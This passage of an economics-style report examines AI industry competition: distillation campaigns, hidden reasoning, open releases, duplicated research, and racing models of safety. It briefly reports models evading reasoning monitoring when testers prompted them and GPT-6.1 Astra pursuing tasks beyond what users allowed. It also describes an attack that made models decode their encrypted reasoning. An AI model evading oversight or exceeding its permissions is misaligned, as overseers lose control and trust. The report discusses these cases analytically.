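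A competitor usually can't see these probabilities, but it can send the teacher many questions, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or to write tasks for the student to practise on.

Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

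Copying is tempting because it costs far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading system. As a rough estimate, if each of the 16 million answers contained 2,000 tokens, a customer paying Anthropic's current flagship price of $40 per million tokens would have spent about $1.3 million. Answers ten times as long would have cost about $13 million. The copier still needs a capable model to start from and computing power to train it, but the copied model's owner has already paid to find out which answers are good.

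It is unclear how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it the core of six companies' development strategy, but its details are not always reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had given that model away under a permissive licence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says more cautiously that nobody outside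 the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

### Terms against building competitors

OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers from using the company's output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* contain a similar ban that also covers competing products and services.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that American courts would enforce such terms. Companies probably have no copyright in a model's output, and perhaps none in its weights, since copyright does not protect purely functional things. Some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Laws against restraining competition are another obstacle.

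Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers on a public website, a competitor who finds them there has not agreed to Anthropic's terms. Henderson and Lemley also point out that the companies trained their models on material from the internet, generally without permission, and now object when others do much the same to them.

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no case of a developer suing for damages or an injunction over its terms, though several developers had suspended accounts. The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 are also mostly technical, such as detecting suspicious patterns of requests and closing accounts. The terms do at least give a company a clear reason to close an account. But if Henderson and Lemley are right, a company that wants to keep rivals from learning from its model will have to hide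 the most useful material.

### Hidden reasoning

The most useful material is probably the model's reasoning. Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps often contain information that the answer leaves out. If a student model is trained on failed attempts as well as the correct proof, it can learn how to find a proof and not just what one looks like.

OpenAI has hidden the raw text of its models' reasoning since it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Customers see a summary instead. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) reports that some customers who asked o1 about its reasoning received warnings by email. OpenAI's reasons at the time included user experience, its wish to monitor the raw text, and "competitive advantage".

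Hiding the reasoning is awkward because the model needs its earlier steps to continue a conversation. OpenAI encrypts these steps and sends them to the customer's software, which returns them with the next request, so OpenAI does not have to store them. In July 2026 people found that they could expose the reasoning by copying the encrypted block into another conversation and asking the model to write it out in plain text. They did not have to break the encryption, because the model could read the block.

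OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed this on 30 September. The company had seen 16,000 such requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no evidence for this and declined to share any, citing security. OpenAI also did not say how many of the attempts had worked.

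Anthropic and Google had the same weakness as OpenAI. In early July, independent researchers had tested all three companies by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out. The researchers told the companies, and the attack later stopped working.

In November OpenAI reported stronger defences against attempts to extract its models' reasoning. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI was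 taking action against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts every week.

The company also measured how much the exact reasoning helps a copier. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact reasoning and the other with what an ordinary customer sees. After the first stage of training, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, that student was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested. With less computing power, the other student did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Exact reasoning therefore gives a copier some advantage, but even when it is hidden, a student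 can learn a lot from ordinary answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic now pass signs of such attacks to other model providers, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* covers this cooperation. Competitors have a reason to share this information, because if OpenAI helps Anthropic block a copier, the two leaders stay level with each other and both become harder for others to catch.

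### Software and protocols

Companies share the tools they use to build and connect models much more freely. In 2017, Meta released PyTorch, a programming framework that handles the mathematics of training neural networks. OpenAI adopted it as its standard framework in 2020, and in 2022 Meta transferred it to a foundation that several competitors help run. Google has released JAX, a similar framework, and OpenAI has released Triton, a language for writing fast programs for AI chips.

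Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools without a standard takes up to 1,000 connectors, one for each pair. If each application and each tool supports the same protocol, 110 implementations are enough. OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP in 2025.

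In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP); OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents; and Block contributed an agent called goose. Giving up control of MCP made it safer for competitors to build on, since Anthropic could no longer change it at will to suit Claude.

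DeepSeek shares software that is closer to its core business. TechNode reported in December 2026 that the company had released the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is inference code, which produces answers from a finished model rather than training a new one. It should help anyone who wants to run DeepSeek's open weights without Nvidia's chips, which American export rules make hard to get in China.

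### Safety tests and findings

Laboratories also publish many of their safety tests and a good deal of research on how models go wrong. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model talks to another in made-up situations and looks for bad behaviour such as deception. Any competitor can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models that summer and published the results.

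Some of the findings reflect badly on the company that publishes them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, discloses that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to.

### The economics of giving things away

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) why skilled programmers worked for free on projects such as the operating system Linux. They found that many were fixing problems they had themselves. Programmers could also earn a reputation that led to a better job, because everyone could see who had written which part. Both motives exist in AI. Engineers at Meta needed PyTorch for their own work, and researchers who publish a paper can show it to their next employer.

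Companies also have a motive to release software when they sell *complements* to it. Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. Lerner and Tirole argued that a company gains by releasing its software when the extra profit from a complement exceeds the profit it gives up on the software.

Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring a company an extra $2 billion in profit from cloud computing. If the company earns $20 billion from selling access to the model and would lose half of that, it should keep the weights private. If it earns only $1 billion from access, it should release them, even if it would lose all of that income. This is why Lerner and Tirole expected companies that were behind in a market to be more willing than the leader to open their software.

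Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended Chinese open models in July 2026 by saying, "Free AI should be great for chips." If a customer will pay up to $100 for a finished task, a $60 model leaves at most $40 for computing, while a free model leaves the whole $100. This gives Nvidia a good reason to release its own Nemotron models, with much of their data and code.

| What the company gives away | What it sells | How the gift may help |
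|---|---|---|
| Meta: PyTorch | Advertising | Outsiders improve a tool that Meta's engineers use |
| Anthropic: MCP | Access to Claude | Claude can do more for customers, so they use it more |
| Nvidia: Nemotron models | Chips | More people need chips to run and adapt models |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss | Access to stronger models | Some developers choose OpenAI's weights over a competitor's |
| DeepSeek: weights and inference code | Low-priced access to its models | More people try the models and build tools for them |

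A follower can also use a free model to limit what the leader charges. Suppose the leader's model is worth $100 to a customer and the follower's is worth $70. If the follower charges $40, the customer gains $30 by choosing it, so the leader can charge up to $70. If the follower's model is free, the leader can charge only $30. This example leaves out the cost of running the models, which somebody has to pay even when the weights are free. Anthropic and OpenAI cut the price of their flagship models by 20 per cent in November, but they also compete with each other, so the cuts are weak evidence that open weights push leaders' prices down.

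Followers may have other reasons to share. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast. He considered a team that keeps learning the real asset, and said that openness earns respect and attracts talent. His point about respect and talent applies Lerner and Tirole's reputation motive to a whole company.

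### Cases that fit badly

The rule that leaders keep and followers share does not explain why Meta closed its models while it was behind the leading laboratories. Comparing the profit a company would lose by sharing with the profit it would gain explains this better, because Meta had begun to sell what it used to give away. The comparison also fits Alibaba's closed flagship, if the company now expects to earn more from its best model than from the extra cloud business that open weights would bring. But one can always explain an exception by supposing that expected profits changed, so the theory makes predictions only when outsiders can see those profits.

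DeepSeek's release of code for Huawei chips only partly fits this pattern. Liang told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer. By making the chips more useful to everyone, DeepSeek may face more competition for them. The release makes more sense over several years, because more users could lead to better software and a larger supply of chips.

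DeepMind reportedly held back research on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, which is strange because a company that cared only about beating its rival would presumably publish such work at once. It may have wanted to avoid a fight in which each company publishes the other's flaws. Keeping quiet would then benefit both companies but harm their customers, who wouldn't learn about the flaws.

Published safety research is the largest exception. A company that tells competitors how to find dangerous behaviour saves them money, and one that describes its own failures may lose customers. Some of this research has also proved very valuable commercially. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgments, partly to make AI do what people want. The method later became an essential step in making chatbots useful, and every competitor could use it.

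Self-interest can explain part of this. An accident at one company could bring regulation or public anger on all of them, so each benefits when its rivals are safer. Safety research also attracts staff who care about the subject and reassures business customers. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95 on the transparency index, and the three highest scorers all focus on business customers. Publishing a test can also make the publisher look good. When Anthropic released Petri, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the accompanying comparison.

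These benefits may not outweigh the disadvantages of publishing. OpenAI could have reassured customers about Astra more easily by saying less about how it might evade monitoring. Companies published a lot of safety research before any law required it, though new laws, including one in California, now require some disclosure from the largest developers. The simplest explanation is that many safety researchers want other laboratories to use their work, and their employers have so far preferred to let them publish rather than risk losing them.

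### Secrecy for advantage and secrecy against misuse

A company can keep something secret because a competitor would profit from it, or because a criminal could do harm with it. Often both are true. OpenAI's main argument in 2026 for hiding its models' reasoning is that a copy might have the original's hacking skills without its safeguards. The danger is real, and Anthropic makes the same argument. But a student model that learns to find security flaws from this reasoning also learns to write software, which customers pay for. OpenAI's experiment with the two students therefore can't show which motive matters more to the company.

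The history of a restriction can help show whether its motive is safety or competition. When OpenAI hid its models' reasoning in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Models were then much worse at hacking than they are now, so the safety argument for hiding the reasoning has become stronger, but it can't be the whole explanation for a practice that began earlier. By contrast, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A company that wanted only an advantage would have had little reason to make the release depend on such evidence, or to go through with it.

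DeepMind's six-month embargo makes more sense as protection against competitors than against misuse. A new training method loses much of its value once rivals have found it themselves, but information that helps people build weapons is still dangerous after six months. An embargo can protect the public by giving a company time to fix a flaw, though that applies more to research on security holes than to better training methods.

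Some secrets, such as how much electricity a training run used, have no plausible connection with misuse. The danger of misuse also doesn't explain why companies say so little about where most of their training data comes from. Fear of lawsuits may explain that better than competition or safety, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

The best evidence for a safety motive comes from restrictions that cost a company sales. According to Xataka (2026), OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready for its developer conference but cancelled the launch the day before. In alignment tests, the model had carried on with tasks beyond what users had allowed. The cancellation lost OpenAI money and publicity and gave it no obvious competitive advantage. OpenAI was not protecting a trade secret, though it may have been protecting its reputation as much as the public.

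Limited releases are harder to judge. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it needed stronger safeguards before release. Google initially released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers. These restrictions make sense if defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. They also keep the newest models away from competitors who might distil them.

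Safety and competitive motives can overlap closely, as they do in the safeguards that distinguish Claude Fable from Claude Mythos. In version 5.1, these safeguards covered biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Biology and cybersecurity are fields where a stranger could do great harm. Help with AI research is also dangerous if it speeds up a process that nobody can control, but it is the help a competing laboratory would want most. Anthropic gave both safety and competitive reasons for removing evidence about faster research from METR's assessment.

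Outsiders could better judge whether a laboratory restricts a model only to prevent misuse if they knew who gets access. If misuse were the only concern, the laboratory should be willing to let a vetted researcher from a competitor study the model under supervision. But Xataka points out that the companies choose who gets access by criteria that outsiders cannot audit. Google published Argon's test results itself, and few independent researchers could check them because Google had given so few people access.

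## Effects on the speed and quality of progress

A race can bring more money and more attempts to a field while making each attempt less useful to everyone else. Researchers can't observe how AI would have developed over the last ten years if laboratories had cooperated, so the best measurements of how racing affects research come from biology. The evidence from AI is more recent and much patchier.

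### More money and more approaches

Spending on AI research has grown very fast. OpenAI's research and development costs rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, nearly four times what it was a year earlier. Rivalry probably explains some of this growth, since contest theory predicts that competitors spend more than they would if they cooperated. The figures don't show how much, because a company without rivals would also invest in better models if customers would pay for them.

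Competition can also keep a field from relying on a single approach that turns out to be wrong. Suppose that each approach to a problem has a 20 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If five laboratories try five different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If all five try the same approach, it is still 20 per cent. A single organisation could also pay for five approaches, but its managers might cancel the ones they didn't believe in, which they couldn't do if competitors were running them.

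Competition insures against a failed approach only if competitors try different things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the companies with the most computing power may prefer proven methods because they lose more when a gamble fails. Companies with less have to find ways to use it more efficiently. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power and compares several answers to the same question. But Epoch credits the richest companies with many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer. Epoch relies on well-known examples rather than a count, so this is weak evidence about how varied the leaders' research is.

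### The race to read the human genome

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft before the near-perfect sequence it had originally planned. Both teams published drafts in February 2001, and the public project finished in April 2003. Many observers thought Celera's arrival caused the faster schedule. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because there was no similar project without a rival to compare it with.

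The race also held back some of the research that followed. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera let anyone look at its data and let academics use it freely for non-commercial work, but a company that wanted to sell something based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003. This was expected, yet some drug companies paid Celera $5–15 million a year rather than wait.

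Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured how Celera's exclusive control of some gene sequences affected later research. Of 27,882 genes, 1,682 had at some point been available only from Celera. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

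Part of this difference arose because the public project had started with genes that doctors already thought important, rather than because of Celera's restrictions. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time, and found that research on a gene increased once it became public. She also compared the Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it would be in, so the comparison is close to a randomized experiment. Scientists were soon publishing about as many papers a year on the second group as on the first, but knowledge of how the second group affected the body still lagged years later. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research. Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

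Even so, the race may have been worth it. If Celera made the sequence of all of the nearly 28,000 genes available two years sooner, that gain has to be weighed against restrictions that affected 6 per cent of them for at most two years. Williams does not calculate the net effect, which depends on how much of the faster schedule was due to Celera.

AI research also builds on earlier results, so private findings probably slow it down. The loss could be larger than in genetics. Scientists could see Celera's data, whereas outsiders can't see a laboratory's secret training method, and a rival that rediscovers the method may also keep it secret. No public project is on course to publish everything by a known date. The loss could also be smaller, because a researcher who can't use one training method can often use another, whereas a gene has no substitute. Outsiders can also build products on a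 private model by paying for access. The 20 to 30 per cent loss in genetics is good evidence that even short-lived restrictions can matter, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage in AI.

### Faster and poorer protein structures

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this idea on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when each team worked and how good its result is. One measure of quality is resolution, the smallest detail visible in the experimental data, which a scientist can't improve by writing a more persuasive paper.

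Hill and Stein predicted how important each protein would seem to a scientist choosing a project, using facts such as the number of earlier papers about it. Scientists working on proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60 per cent more likely to be racing another team than those working on proteins at the 10th. They also finished more than two months sooner, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

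Adjusting for the complexity of proteins made little difference to the results, which suggests that quality didn't fall just because important proteins are harder to work on. Some US government-funded teams were assigned to cover a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. These teams had less reason to rush, and their quality fell less as proteins became more important. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists were asked to imagine. Scientists who imagined more competition expected to finish sooner and do fewer checks. More than 8,000 researchers in several other sciences gave broadly similar answers.

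Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. A scientist who could get a good structure in a year might rush out a poorer one in six months. If someone else then spends a year producing the good one, the work has taken eighteen months instead of twelve. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The higher figure includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original, so the true cost is probably closer to the lower one.

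The scientists may also have been rushing more than they needed to. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race got 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, whereas scientists expected them to get 59 per cent fewer (Kellogg Insight, 2025). The paper's 2023 version found that losing made a team only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. An exaggerated fear of coming second can therefore make people rush even when second place is fairly well rewarded. AI executives may make the same mistake, since the second company in their market also earns a great deal, but nobody has compared the losses they expect from coming second with the actual losses.

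Hill and Stein say another field would show the same pattern only if its researchers agree on which projects are promising, losing carries a substantial penalty, and quality comes more from steady work than from lucky breakthroughs. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, because laboratories watch the same test scores and customers soon move to better models. It meets the third only in part, because cleaning data and checking experiments take steady work, but a new training method may come from a sudden idea.

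The harm from rushing also depends on whether others can improve the result without starting again. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a survey of eggs proteins from 700 bird species. If the researcher had rushed and published only 350, another scientist could have added the rest without repeating anything. Much of AI is like the bird survey, because a company can repair its software or give a model more post-training after release. But a serious mistake in pre-training may force it to repeat weeks or months of work. Racing probably lowers the quality of some AI research, but no study has measured this, and the size of the effect in structural biology is a poor guide to its size in AI.

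### How quickly methods spread

Secrecy does less damage if rivals soon learn each new method. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts protein structures. Epoch AI notes that a small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information. After OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, several laboratories followed within months. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

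Methods spread because researchers change jobs, talk to one another, and can work backwards from what a company has released. Sometimes a laboratory only needs to learn that something is possible, because it can then shift its effort from ten uncertain ideas to the one a competitor has just shown to work.

The seven-month and four-month delays are only two cases, and both involve famous products that everyone wanted to copy. Nobody can measure how long a laboratory's training trick takes to spread if no outsider has heard of it, so the known cases probably make the usual delay look shorter than it is. Epoch also reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that open models small enough to run on a personal computer's graphics chip reach the performance of the best models within about a year. This measures how fast abilities spread, which can be faster than the spread of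 methods because a follower can distil a model without learning how its developer trained it.

Even a laboratory that learned a method on the day of its release would need time to use it. Epoch's example is a three-month training run, during which the leader also makes progress. Publishing the method earlier would shorten this delay for everyone. In Gan's model, if all laboratories published their findings immediately, they would all work from a shared frontier.

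Fast imitation can reduce the variety of approaches in the field. When one laboratory succeeds with reasoning models, its competitors have good reason to drop other ideas and build reasoning models too. They avoid wasting money on worse approaches, but the field has fewer alternatives if the popular approach stops working. The laboratories' similar designs suggest that variety has already narrowed to some extent. It is impossible to know whether the field has missed a better method as a result, because nobody has built the alternatives at the same scale.

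### Paying for the same experiments twice

Laboratories use most of their research computing power for experiments rather than for training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going to the final training of released models. The rest paid for things like trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models.

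A follower that could learn from the leaders what works should be able to skip many of these experiments and spend a larger share of its research computing on final training. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies. MiniMax spent 22.6 per cent of its research computing on final training, which fits the idea, but Z.ai spent only 12.3 per cent. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but followers still seem to do a great deal of their own experimenting. Some of it is unavoidable, since a method that works in one company's model may fail in another's.

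No published study measures how many of these experiments another laboratory has already done, but a rough calculation for 2025 gives an idea of the money involved. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft, and the calculation treats all of this as computing. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts Anthropic's spending on training at $4.1 billion. If final training took 10 per cent of that, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, about $3.7 billion was left for experiments. It is not known how many of those experiments OpenAI also paid for.

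| Share of Anthropic's experimental spending that repeated OpenAI's work | Duplicated spending | Share of the two companies' research computing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.9 billion | 6% |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | 13% |
| 75% | $2.8 billion | 19% |

The percentages in the first column are assumptions, so the table shows only a range of possibilities. If final training took 23 per cent, as at MiniMax, the middle figure would be $1.6 billion. The calculation also leaves out every other developer, and spending has risen since. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. On the same assumptions, half of its experiments in those six months would have cost about $2.7 billion, though some of the $5.9 billion paid for everyday use of Claude rather than research.

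More competitors means more duplicated work. If two laboratories with equal budgets have half of their experiments in common, a quarter of their total spending is duplicated. If five such laboratories all run that same half, 40 per cent of their total spending is duplicated.

Repeated work can be useful. A second laboratory may discover that the first one's result was a fluke, and its staff learn by doing the experiment. Two teams working on the same problem may also find different solutions. *Academia x Industry* (2026), which discusses computer chip research, warns that teams risk making the same innovations in parallel, but it also expects competing solutions to differ enough to be worth combining. Combining them is harder when each company keeps its solution secret.

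AI agents could make duplication much more common. *MACC* (2026) argues that large numbers of agents will repeatedly test the same hypotheses unless they can see one another's intermediate results. A company can let its own agents share results, as OpenAI did when it passed the best ideas between groups working on the Navier–Stokes problem. But a company has no similar arrangement with a competitor's agents, which may be working on the same problem.

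The alternative to racing is *pooling*, in which developers share their findings as soon as they have them. Suppose two laboratories each spend 100 on experiments, and half of each laboratory's experiments duplicate the other's. Together they spend 200 and get 150 worth of distinct results. With perfect pooling, they could get the same results for 150. But they might also choose to spend less on experiments, because neither could get ahead by outspending the other. Racing produces more distinct results only if it makes them spend over a third more than they would if they pooled. If only a quarter of the experiments overlapped, the threshold would be about 14 per cent.

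Given how fast research budgets have grown, rivalry may well have raised spending by more than a third. In that case, racing has probably sped up AI research so far, though each discovery has been expensive. This is an inference from spending and an assumed overlap, and it leaves out what outsiders might have contributed if they had known what the laboratories know.

### What outsiders can no longer study

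Those contributions are the hardest part to estimate, because they would have come from research that nobody did. Outsiders can still test how a finished model behaves, but to find out why, they often need to train two models that differ in only one respect and compare them. That requires the details of the training and the computing power to repeat it.

Frontier laboratories are publishing fewer details about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that they have stopped reporting even the number of weights. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that when scientists use private models as research tools, others may be unable to repeat the work if a company changes or withdraws the model.

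Outsiders have fallen behind partly because of secrecy and partly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that at this rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The cluster of chips for a training run costs roughly ten times as much as the run, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A university could not repeat such a run even with complete instructions, but it could test many of the methods on smaller models, so publishing them would still help.

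Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's fully open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights because Ai2 carefully selected and cleaned its training data. Ai2 publishes its data and code, so anyone can check which steps mattered and use them in another model. The results suggest that open research can still find substantial improvements, though matching Grok 4 on several tests doesn't make OLMo as capable overall.

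Some useful infrastructure is also too expensive for one university and too helpful to competitors for a company to provide. In biology, one example is the Protein Data Bank. Scientists around the world contribute to it, most journals have required them to do so since 1999, and DeepMind used its structures to train AlphaFold. AI has public datasets and software, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have started to pay for shared computing power. But no comparable archive exists for the experiments that laboratories run before training a large model. Records of failed experiments would be especially valuable because each laboratory could avoid its competitors' mistakes, but no laboratory wants to be the first to publish its own because doing so would help its competitors.

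Without such records, outsiders can't tell how much duplication slows progress. If laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, repeating a competitor's work takes chips away from new ideas and delays discoveries. If they are short of good ideas, duplication wastes money but not much time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one attempt to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, and reports that it was inconclusive. The paper suggests that laboratories could randomly assign teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power or, much more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

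## Why racing developers take less care: the models and an experiment

In the contests described so far, a losing developer loses only what it spent. But if an AI system can cause a disaster, a developer that hurries also endangers its competitors and the public. The *hazard externality* is the part of this danger that falls on others, so the developer ignores it when deciding how much care to take. Several mathematical models describe how competitors trade safety for speed when they share the danger, and one recent experiment put people in a similar position.

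### How much safety to give up

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed *capability*, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

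Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its *enmity*. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if its rival won might have an enmity of 1 without hating the rival. The disaster could be extinction, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model also fits an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, because every firm would lose the prize.

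Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, and both know this. If both choose complete safety, A wins with a score of −0.2 against B's −0.4, and nothing goes wrong. But B could win by cutting its safety to 0.7, which would raise its score to −0.1. With an enmity of 1, A's win is worth nothing to B, so B would gain by taking a 70 per cent chance of success instead. A would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

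The cuts stop when B no longer gains by matching A. If A's safety is *s*, B needs a safety of *s* − 0.2 to draw level, so winning would be worth *s* − 0.2 to B. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity, and the two are equal when *s* = 0.2/*e*. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. B never builds anything, but A cuts its safety because B might. With an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5 the chance is 60 per cent, and with 0.2 or less A can be completely safe.

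More teams make the race closer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

These percentages depend on the made-up capability scale and are not forecasts. If capability ranges up to 2 instead of 1, precautions matter less to who wins, and the risk with two teams falls from 67 to 42 per cent. Halving the enmity has the same effect.

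### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, no team knows even its own, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
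|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about where they stand in the race. Suppose two such teams have an enmity of 0.5. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 10 percentage points, and each extra win is worth 0.5 more to it than a loss, so it gains 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those races the cut only adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The gain and loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to make the cut. A team that knows it is slightly behind can cut safety only when doing so would change who wins.

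A race can be more dangerous or safer when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. A team that learns it is weak will take large risks in the hope that its rivals are weak too. With an enmity of 0.5, this makes private knowledge the most dangerous case in the table. But with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, two teams run a lower risk with private knowledge (33 per cent) than with public knowledge (42 per cent).

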